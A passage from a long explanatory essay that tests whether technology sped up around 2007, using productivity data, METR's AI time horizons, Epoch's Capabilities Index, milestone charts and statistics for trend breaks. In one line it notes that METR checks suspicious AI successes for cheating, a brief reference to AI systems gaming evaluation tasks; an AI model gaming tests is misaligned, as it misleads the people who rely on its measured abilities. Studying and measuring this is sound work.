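BLS divides its periods by business cycles, so its table can't show when the slowdown began. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, Fernald (2014) used a statistical test to find when average growth changed, and estimated that labour productivity slowed at the end of 2003. The estimate moves to early 2006 if output is measured from incomes instead of spending, and it is early 2005 for TFP adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. All of these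 dates are before 2007. The economists Kahn and Rich, using a different method, also found a switch to slow growth around 2004.

This timing is hard to reconcile with Friedman's view that the 2008 crisis kept society from benefiting from the new technology. Fernald found that productivity grew about as slowly in the four years before the recession as in the six years after it began. TFP fell by about 5% during the recession but recovered quickly, much as it had after earlier deep recessions. The crisis can't have started the productivity slowdown, though it may have delayed the political reforms Friedman wanted.

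Fernald also found that the productivity slowdown was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use a lot of it. Housing, finance and natural resources, the obvious bubble sectors, did not account for it. He concluded that computers and the internet had given productivity an exceptional but temporary boost from the mid-1990s, and that firms had already made the easy gains by the mid-2000s. Productivity growth was therefore slowing shortly before 2007 in the industries where a digital take-off should have been most visible.

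This was hard to see at the time because early official figures overstated productivity. Almost every revision from 2005 to 2014 lowered them. Until a revision in 2010, productivity seemed to have risen steadily throughout the recession.

### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

One reply to this evidence is that the statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people spend, but web searches and phone photos are free. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this idea in four ways, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. His starting point is that American output in 2017 would have been at least $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace.

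He first compared countries, because if uncounted digital services explained the slowdown, productivity should have slowed more where information technology matters more. Productivity slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the technology sector's share of the economy or the share of households with broadband.

Next he collected about a dozen studies that estimate what the new digital products are worth to their users. Most of the estimates for the United States are between $100 billion and $200 billion. The highest, $850 billion, is less than a third of the missing output, and it includes revenue that GDP already counts.

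For his third test, Syverson assumed that the technology industries had produced the missing $3 trillion. Their measured output grew by about $600 billion between 2004 and 2015, so statisticians would have captured only a sixth of the true increase. Output per hour in these industries would have risen by 415%, rather than the official 80%. Syverson calls these figures striking but admits that he cannot prove them impossible.

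Finally, he compared national income with national output, which in principle are equal. Measured income has been higher since 2004, but the gap opened in 1998, before productivity slowed, and the extra income went to profits rather than wages. Both facts count against the explanation some people give, that technology companies pay high salaries to create products that they then give away.

The second test is probably the strongest, because it compares the missing output directly with estimates of the free products' value. The four tests show that undervaluing free services can't explain most of the slowdown, although the statistics may still value those services incorrectly. That explanation would require measurement to have become much worse at about the time the slowdown began.

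A related objection is that productivity can slow without any slowdown in technology. Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* sets out the economist Dietrich Vollrath's argument for this. Growth in American GDP per person fell from 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1% in the first two decades of the twenty-first. Vollrath attributes 0.80 points of that 1.25-point drop to human capital, mainly because the workforce stopped growing relative to the population. He attributes another 0.20 points to people spending more on services, 0.15 to less reallocation of workers and businesses, and 0.10 to fewer people moving house.

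The shift to services matters because overall TFP growth is an average weighted by spending. Suppose TFP grows by 2% a year in goods and 0.5% in services. If people spend 60% of their money on goods, the overall rate is 1.4%, but if they spend only 40% on goods, it falls to 1.1%, although neither sector has slowed. Vollrath's argument is a good reason not to treat TFP as a direct measure of technology. It is less convincing as an explanation of the mid-2000s slowdown, since a shift in spending between sectors would not cause the fall in growth that Fernald found within the industries that make and use information technology.

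### Are the gains only delayed?

The other main reply is that the slowdown is real but the benefits should come later. Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, useful in almost every industry, but firms have to reorganise work and retrain staff before they gain much from them. Official statistics count little of this effort as output, so they understate productivity while firms are making the changes and overstate it later, when firms benefit from them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

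Syverson finds a precedent in the spread of electric motors and combustion engines. From 1890 to about 1915, American labour productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year. It then grew by around 3% a year for a decade, slowed until the mid-1930s and sped up again. Productivity growth in the information technology era had followed the same pattern up to 2017, with slow growth from about 1970, a boom from 1995 to 2005 and another slowdown. Fernald's data also show a shorter delay, as TFP surged in industries that used a lot of information technology in the early 2000s, when spending on the technology was already slowing.

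Recent figures fit the delay argument better than those from the 2010s did. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which covers official data released in November, reports that labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to a Polish newspaper report, Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, the Bureau also revised its growth estimates upwards, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

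That only brings growth back to normal. Its average since 1947 is 2.1% a year, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). TFP grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, still below the 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points between the last two business cycles. TFP accounts for 0.4 points of that, and the rest came from more capital per hour and changes in the workforce.

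It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from technology. The Productivity Institute's *US productivity growth rebounds in 2025 second quarter* warned that recent gains might be cyclical, although lasting improvements from new technology could be starting to appear. The institute's *Q1 2026* later described a possible "productivity revival" as a much-discussed topic. The Bureau's TFP figure for 2025 is also preliminary because it draws on six types of capital instead of the usual 90.

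Even if the revival lasts, it would not show that 2007 in particular was important. In Syverson's precedent, the second acceleration began about 45 years after the new technology started to spread. Forty-five years after 1970 is 2015, a few years before American productivity picked up. That is a reasonable match for a single precedent, but it would make the recent gains a second wave from computers as a whole. Anyone who credits the launches of 2007 has to say in advance how long their effects should take, because otherwise slow growth could never count against the claim.

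### Does 2007 stand out?

The table groups the series by the direction of any change. For adoption, it compares radio and television with smartphones.

| Series | Earlier pace | Later pace | Date of change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster** | | | | |
| AI training compute | Doubled every 20 months | Doubled every 6 months | About 2010 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Genome sequencing cost | Halved every 15 months | Fell 75% within 2008; halved every 14 months on average to 2022 | January 2008 | NHGRI, DataHub |
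| Solar module price | Roughly flat, 2004–08 | Fell 24% a year, 2009–14 | About 2009 | International Renewable Energy Agency |
| **Slower** | | | | |
| Processor clock speed | Exponential growth | Flat | 2004 | Rieber |
| DRAM capacity per chip | Grew 41% a year | Grew 19% a year | 2006 | Rieber |
| Hard disk cost | Fell exponentially | Rose, then nearly flat | October 2011 | Rieber |
| US labour productivity | Grew 2.7% a year, 2000–07 | Grew 1.5% a year, 2007–19 | 2003 to 2006 | Fernald, BLS |
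| US total factor productivity | Grew 1.3% a year, 2000–07 | Grew 0.6% a year, 2007–19 | 2005 | Fernald, BLS |
| **Unchanged, or no clear break** | | | | |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled every 24 months | Doubled every 30 months | None given | Friedman |
| Computations per dollar | Exponential growth | Exponential growth | None | Rieber |
| Graphics processor performance per dollar | No data before 2006 | Doubled every 2.5 years | None | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu |
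| Lithium-ion cell price | Fell 13% a year | Fell 13% a year | None tested | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Adoption (ratio of owners to non-owners) | Doubled every 2.4 years (radio) or 1 year (television) | Doubled every 2.1 years (smartphones) | None | ITIF, Gizmodo, Pew |

The year 2007 does not stand out. Seven trends changed pace in the nine years from 2003 to 2011, counting the two productivity measures as one. If those dates were scattered at random, two or three would be expected to fall between 2006 and 2008. Two clearly did. The DRAM trend slowed in 2006, and the genome sequencing trend sped up in January 2008.

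Friedman could fairly object that the evidence on chips and batteries covers single technologies, while his argument is about how technologies combined. But a powerful combination should eventually raise productivity, and American productivity grew more slowly after 2007 than during the internet boom. Some of the products launched on his list changed daily life, but the measurements don't show that technology as a whole began to grow faster when they appeared.

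## How much depends on what is measured?

Technology as a whole has no unit, so anyone who says that it grows exponentially has picked some measure to stand in for it, such as transistors, dollars or hours of work. A different measure can change the shape of the curve.

### Rescaling a rising series

Any quantity that keeps rising can be made to grow linearly or exponentially by changing the scale on which it is measured. If y = g(t), where g is always increasing and t is in years, then g⁻¹(y) is the date on which the quantity reached y. That date rises by exactly one unit a year, so plotting g⁻¹(y) over time gives a straight line, and plotting e raised to g⁻¹(y) gives an exponential. Both scales keep the levels in their original order and change only the distances between them.

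The number of transistors on Intel's processors grew roughly exponentially from 1971 to 2000, but the number of doublings since 1971 grew roughly linearly, from 0 to about 14. Audio engineers make the same conversion when they use decibels, a scale on which multiplying the power by ten adds ten units.

The shape of a curve therefore means something only if its unit matters for its own sake. A rough test is whether amounts measured in that unit add up. Two 500-watt solar panels can power as much as one 1,000-watt panel. When the price of panels halves, a buyer with a fixed budget gets twice as many, whatever scale the chart uses. A rise from 40 to 80 on an "innovation index" doesn't show that anything has doubled, unless the index's makers can say what there is twice as much of.

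Even among real units, people disagree about which to use. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis cited internet users and transistors per chip as trends that were levelling off. Kurzweil objected, in a reply published with the paper, that neither is a "basic measure". He said the number of people doing anything is bound to saturate, so the right units are bits for communication and calculations per second per dollar for computing. He also set aside GDP, population and nuclear power because they are not information technologies, which makes his law much narrower than a claim about technology in general.

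His reply does offer a usable unit for software, the time needed to solve a fixed problem. He cites the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel, who found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000. These figures are for one problem, and another would give different ones.

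### How METR measures a time horizon

The two best-known measures of AI progress have followed different curves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, has gained points at a roughly steady rate, rising from 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Between the same two models, the time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, doubled about five times, from 4 minutes to more than two hours.

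*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI system's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it.

METR first hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. A task's length is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.

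Next, METR runs the AI system six times on each task and checks suspicious successes for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes of human time. The constant a reflects how capable the system is, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The last step is to find where the curve crosses 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂ t = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For instance, a system with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is only 26 minutes. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are still about ten times too long, because the method ignores differences in difficulty between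 tasks of the same length.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

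Time horizons are measured in minutes, but they cannot be added together. METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. The minutes are labels for levels of difficulty, and the labels depend on the kind of work. Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

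Time-horizon estimates also depend on how the horizon is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, defines it as the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to that of METR's human testers. By this definition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 36 minutes. METR's own estimate for the model in January 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes.

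### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch starts from percentage scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. There are 41 in Epoch AI's current index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and first applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that each score follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the scores at once. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both models' tests.

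The formula doesn't fully determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so percentage growth in the ECI is meaningless. The index rose 19% from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the same gain is 66% in the original paper's units, from 1.60 to 2.65.

We can't tell from the scores whether capability grows linearly or exponentially either. The formula gives the odds, score / (1 − score), as e^(s(C − D)). If we instead measure capability by A = e^C and difficulty by B = e^D, the odds are (A/B)^s and every predicted score stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, which is linear growth in C but exponential growth of 73% a year in A.

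The steady rise is still a finding, because the method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the line to be straight. A bend in the line would be evidence of faster or slower progress, at least on the tests the ECI includes.

The same progress can be linear in ECI points and exponential in time horizon, because ECI points behave like the logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a gain of about 5 points went with one doubling of the horizon. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, which implies nearly five doublings, or a 29-fold increase. METR's figures rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase. Epoch drew its conversion from similar data, so the match doesn't independently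 confirm either measure.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic work, meaning tasks that take many steps. A model can then improve quickly on one axis and slowly on another, so its overall growth depends on how much weight each axis gets.

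### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the relationship between human time and AI difficulty bend to fit the results.

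The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for an AI system turned out to be close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

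Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than a straight-line version did, on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from six systems of GPT-4's generation with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two approaches nearly agree for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result mainly weakens comparisons of growth during 2023 and 2024, when leading systems were crossing the flat stretch, with growth before or since.

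Their model also gives each AI system an abstract ability score, much like Epoch's C. They stretched and shifted these scores, then raised 2 to the power of each result. The values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. This fits the rescaling argument. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a plot of general ability, with an exponential scale of minutes on its vertical axis, than to a plot of task lengths.

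Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay straight for tasks longer than a day, and it might flatten again. If a system that can complete a one-month project can nearly always complete a two-month one, a small gain in ability would double its horizon. Kwa's note for METR mentions the extreme case, in which an AI system with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon. The horizon could then become infinite on a particular date even if ability rose steadily.

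### Where METR runs out of tasks

On 8 May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it posted a notice that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both longer and shorter than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more. By February, even the larger set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

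The estimates were already imprecise well below 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval around the January figure for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human timings add further error, since most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in task lengths could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

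Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to make. According to a comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, the existing human timings took several researcher-years and are still incomplete. The comment adds that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, so an isolated test of that length would be less realistic. If METR's chart flattens near 16 hours, the shortage of tasks is a more likely cause than a slowdown in AI.

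### Percentage scores

Percentage scores cannot go above 100%. Under Epoch's formula, a model whose capability rises steadily will improve slowly on a given benchmark, then quickly, then slowly again. The table shows this for three mathematics benchmarks, using figures from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains harder competition problems, and FrontierMath was written to be harder still.

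| Model | Released | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 111.7 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 129.0 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

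On the competition problems, progress seems to have slowed sharply in 2025. Scores rose by 37 percentage points from o1-mini to o3, and by 7 from o3 to GPT-5. Progress on FrontierMath seems to have sped up, with gains of 9 and then 17 points over the same two steps. The ECI rose by 7.5 points in seven months for the first step, and by 5.3 points in four months for the second.

A benchmark can only detect changes in capability near the difficulty of its questions. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off. A test with 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty is precise over a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widely extends that range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

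Converting scores to odds removes the ceiling, as the ratio of owners to non-owners did for smartphones. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does going from 90% to 98.8%. But near the top, the odds depend on a handful of questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key can lower even a perfect model's score. The error rate may be the most useful number for someone who has to check a system's work, because half as many errors means half as many corrections.

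### Counting milestones

Milestone charts are meant to cover all of technology, and even the history of the universe, by recording how often important events happen. Kurzweil's 2005 book relies on one that runs from the Big Bang to the internet, with ever shorter gaps between events. The data came from Modis, who collected 302 turning points from various lists and grouped them into 28 clusters.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis builds a growth curve for change using only the dates of 28 milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, including the formation of the first stars and the sequencing of the human genome, so the change each one brings is a constant divided by the time until the next.

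On this definition, change grew exponentially with the number of milestones rather than with calendar time. In Modis's exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the last. Change therefore grows hyperbolically in calendar time.

The fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be a new one every six days, and within another year the total change would be infinite. Modis, who was arguing against the exponential, said it implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. This was an understatement, because his fitted curve reached infinity before 2025.

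His list has only three milestones for the twentieth century: modern physics with the car and the aeroplane, then DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy, and then the internet with the human genome. Four events of that size in 2025 would have made the remark come true. Generative AI might count as one, but it is hard to think of three more.

Modis preferred a logistic curve, which put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. He admitted that its slightly better fit was a weak argument. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical and his had its midpoint in the 1990s, he concluded that the universe would end in about 15 billion years. Twenty-eight dates are little evidence for such a conclusion, and the slowdown he predicted rests on the same data as the exponential he rejected.

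Modis (2006) admits in *The Singularity Myth* that the data were poor and that only one of the 14 lists covered the whole period with dates. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis added them himself. A third consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another was a biology professor's assignment for his class. According to Modis, Kurzweil took the 14 lists, added an average that Modis had calculated from 13 of them, and claimed evidence from 15 independent sources.

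Better lists would still be biased towards recent events, because people recall more events from their own time and fewer from each earlier age. Modis conceded that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. A woman once told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will remember either in a thousand years. Friedman's list for 2007 could be biased by hindsight in the same way.

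Modis's dates fit that explanation well. On average, each milestone is about 2.2 times as old as the next one, from the Big Bang to the internet. A list-maker who remembered as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000, and so on for each tenfold step back, would produce this pattern in any century, with the gaps shrinking towards the list-maker's own time.

Old lists of milestones could help distinguish the two explanations. If the crowding comes from memory, milestones chosen in 1900 should bunch up towards 1900, and the singularity date they imply should be earlier than the one implied by newer lists. If the acceleration is real and hyperbolic, old and new lists should point to roughly the same date. The mathematician John von Neumann already had the impression in the 1950s that technology was "approaching some essential singularity", but he gave no date to compare with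 Kurzweil's.

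## Can the data tell an exponential from other curves?

An exponential, the early part of an S-curve and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can look alike for years, so a forecaster can fit the data well with the wrong curve. METR's time horizon is a useful example because two groups of researchers fitted different curves to nearly the same numbers, and both forecasts can now be checked against newer AI systems.

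### The straight line through the logarithms

Since an exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the standard method is to take the logarithm of each observation and find the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* did this for leading AI models released between 2019 and early 2025:

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

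The slope, β, gives a doubling time of 207 days. To find the margin of error, METR redrew its tasks and test runs at random 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. In 95% of the repeats, the doubling time was between 166 and 240 days. That range accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that the trend isn't exponential.

Many people judge the fit by R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, but almost any smoothly rising curve has a high R². *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR took its line's R² of 0.98 as strong evidence of exponential growth. The earlier logistic curve with a ceiling of 20, sampled every five years up to year 30, has an R² of 0.99, although by then it has passed half its ceiling and its growth rate has fallen below 5%. The hyperbolic example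 has an R² of 0.98 over its first six years, although it goes to infinity four years later.

The residuals, the gaps between the points and the line, are more informative. With the logistic curve, the points are below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, and with the hyperbolic curve the pattern is reversed. If the trend is exponential and the measurement errors are independent, points above and below the line should be mixed at random.

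The errors in time horizons are not independent, though, because METR gives every model the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the horizons come out too long. METR therefore trusts the slope of its trend more than any single model's horizon. This is reasonable if the error changes every horizon by the same percentage, but not if it affects only part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. When they re-estimated the horizons of six models in that range, some of their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

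Repeated runs of a task also add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an AI system would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%.

Studies of the AI frontier also have few data points, typically between 10 and 20 models. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, a logistic curve three and a pair of joined lines four. With so few points, a more flexible curve can appear to fit better because it follows the noise.

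The choice of scale matters even more. Some analysts fit a curve to the original values instead of their logarithms, and then the largest values decide the result. Suppose a curve is 10% too low for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes. The error is 16 minutes, or 256 when squared. If the same curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 200 seconds instead of 2, it is wrong by a factor of 100, but the error is only 3.3 minutes, or about 11 when squared. Minimising squared error in minutes therefore favours a curve that makes the second error over one that makes the first.

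### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

The logistic formula shows how late the evidence of a ceiling arrives. Write the curve as y = K / (1 + Ae^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling. Early on, Ae^(−kt) is much larger than 1, so y is close to (K/A)e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. Dividing this exponential by the logistic curve gives

exponential / logistic = 1 / (1 − y/K)

The gap between the two therefore depends only on y/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. The last column of the table gives time in doublings at the early growth rate.

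| Share of the ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential over the logistic | Doubling times left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 11% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 |

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, a single measurement could not distinguish an exponential from a curve with a ceiling until the latter had reached about half its ceiling.

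Telling the curves apart is harder still in practice, because nobody knows the early exponential exactly. An analyst fits an exponential to all the data, including the part that has begun to bend, so the fitted growth rate is lower than the early one and partly absorbs the bend. For the logistic curve with a ceiling of 20, the best exponential is within about 13% of all seven points up to year 30, even though the last point is at 55% of the ceiling.

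Estimates of the ceiling are correspondingly poor. Suppose that growth has reached a tenth of its ceiling, so that the latest value is 90% of what the early exponential predicts. If the measured value could be up to 10% too high or too low, it could fall anywhere from 81% to 99% of the prediction. A value of 81% implies a ceiling about five times the present level, while 99% implies a ceiling a hundred times the present level. This calculation also assumes that the early growth rate is known perfectly.

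So early data can't rule out a ceiling or show where one is. A forecaster who expects growth to flatten needs other evidence, such as the number of people left to buy a product or the physical limits of a device.

### Looking for a break

To test for a trend break, an analyst fits one straight line to the logarithms, then fits two lines that meet on the date of the supposed break and whose slopes can differ. The two lines always fit at least as well, because they include the single line as a special case, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

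If the analyst chose the date beforehand, a 5% threshold produces a false alarm one time in twenty. Someone who tries many dates and keeps the best has many chances of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests of neighbouring years share most of their data, so the actual probability is lower but still well above 5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of 20 independent tests needs a threshold of about 0.25%.

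Friedman picked 2007 with hindsight, so a test of that year needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The 5% threshold is fair only on data that had no influence on his choice.

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where a straight line in points is treated as the equivalent of an exponential trend. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one that gave the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards.

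Epoch compared the single line with the broken one using two standard scores, AIC and BIC. A closer fit lowers both scores and each adjustable number adds a penalty, so lower is better. The broken line scored lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Epoch translates the AIC difference into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the break. But 17 data points are few for these formulas, and the usual small-sample correction to AIC reduces the odds to about 4 to 1. The penalty also counts the break date as one adjustable number, which may be too lenient for a date picked from 5,000 candidates.

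Epoch checked its result by drawing new samples from its own data. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. To find the false-alarm rate, an analyst would have to simulate data from a single straight line with similar noise, run the same search for a break, and count how often it finds one as large as Epoch's.

The date is uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, just after the interval ends. The estimated date may be too early because Epoch required its two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, a fit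 with joined lines could only approximate the jump by turning upwards early.

Epoch did not compare the broken line with a smoothly accelerating curve, so its test is better evidence that ECI growth sped up than that it did so on a particular date. Epoch later found that the faster growth had continued. The record ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

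### METR's doubling times

Growth in time horizons seems to have sped up as well. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 was already further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks and published doubling times for three periods. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which METR did not publish for the last row.

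| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns.

If growth were strictly exponential, all three rows would show about the same doubling time. Either a trend break or superexponential growth would produce the shorter times in the later rows. They could also partly result from the choice of starting date, because the last row begins on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where horizons were easy to lengthen.

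Changing the tasks made the trend steeper, even though the models stayed the same. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of the earlier model, GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while the horizon of the later model, GPT-5, rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers them better overall.

These differences have large effects on forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Reaching a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would take about five more doublings. AI systems would get there in February 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in July 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

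The individual horizons became less certain as the models improved. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) reported that it had made a mistake in fitting each model's success curve. An unneeded penalty had made the curves too flat, and removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, because that model was closest to the limit of METR's tasks. Its corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

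In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the logistic curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further to the right.

METR also fitted a range of other curves, and the estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting gives every model the same slope and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours.

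The choice of tasks mattered just as much. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. If METR leaves out the public tasks and also corrects for noise in the task lengths, its lowest estimate is 5 hours 9 minutes.

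### A logistic curve through the same data

Ge and colleagues, who work at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well.

They fitted a logistic curve directly to METR's horizons, in minutes, on the old tasks for 15 leading models, the last released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so by this fit the monthly gains had already begun to shrink.

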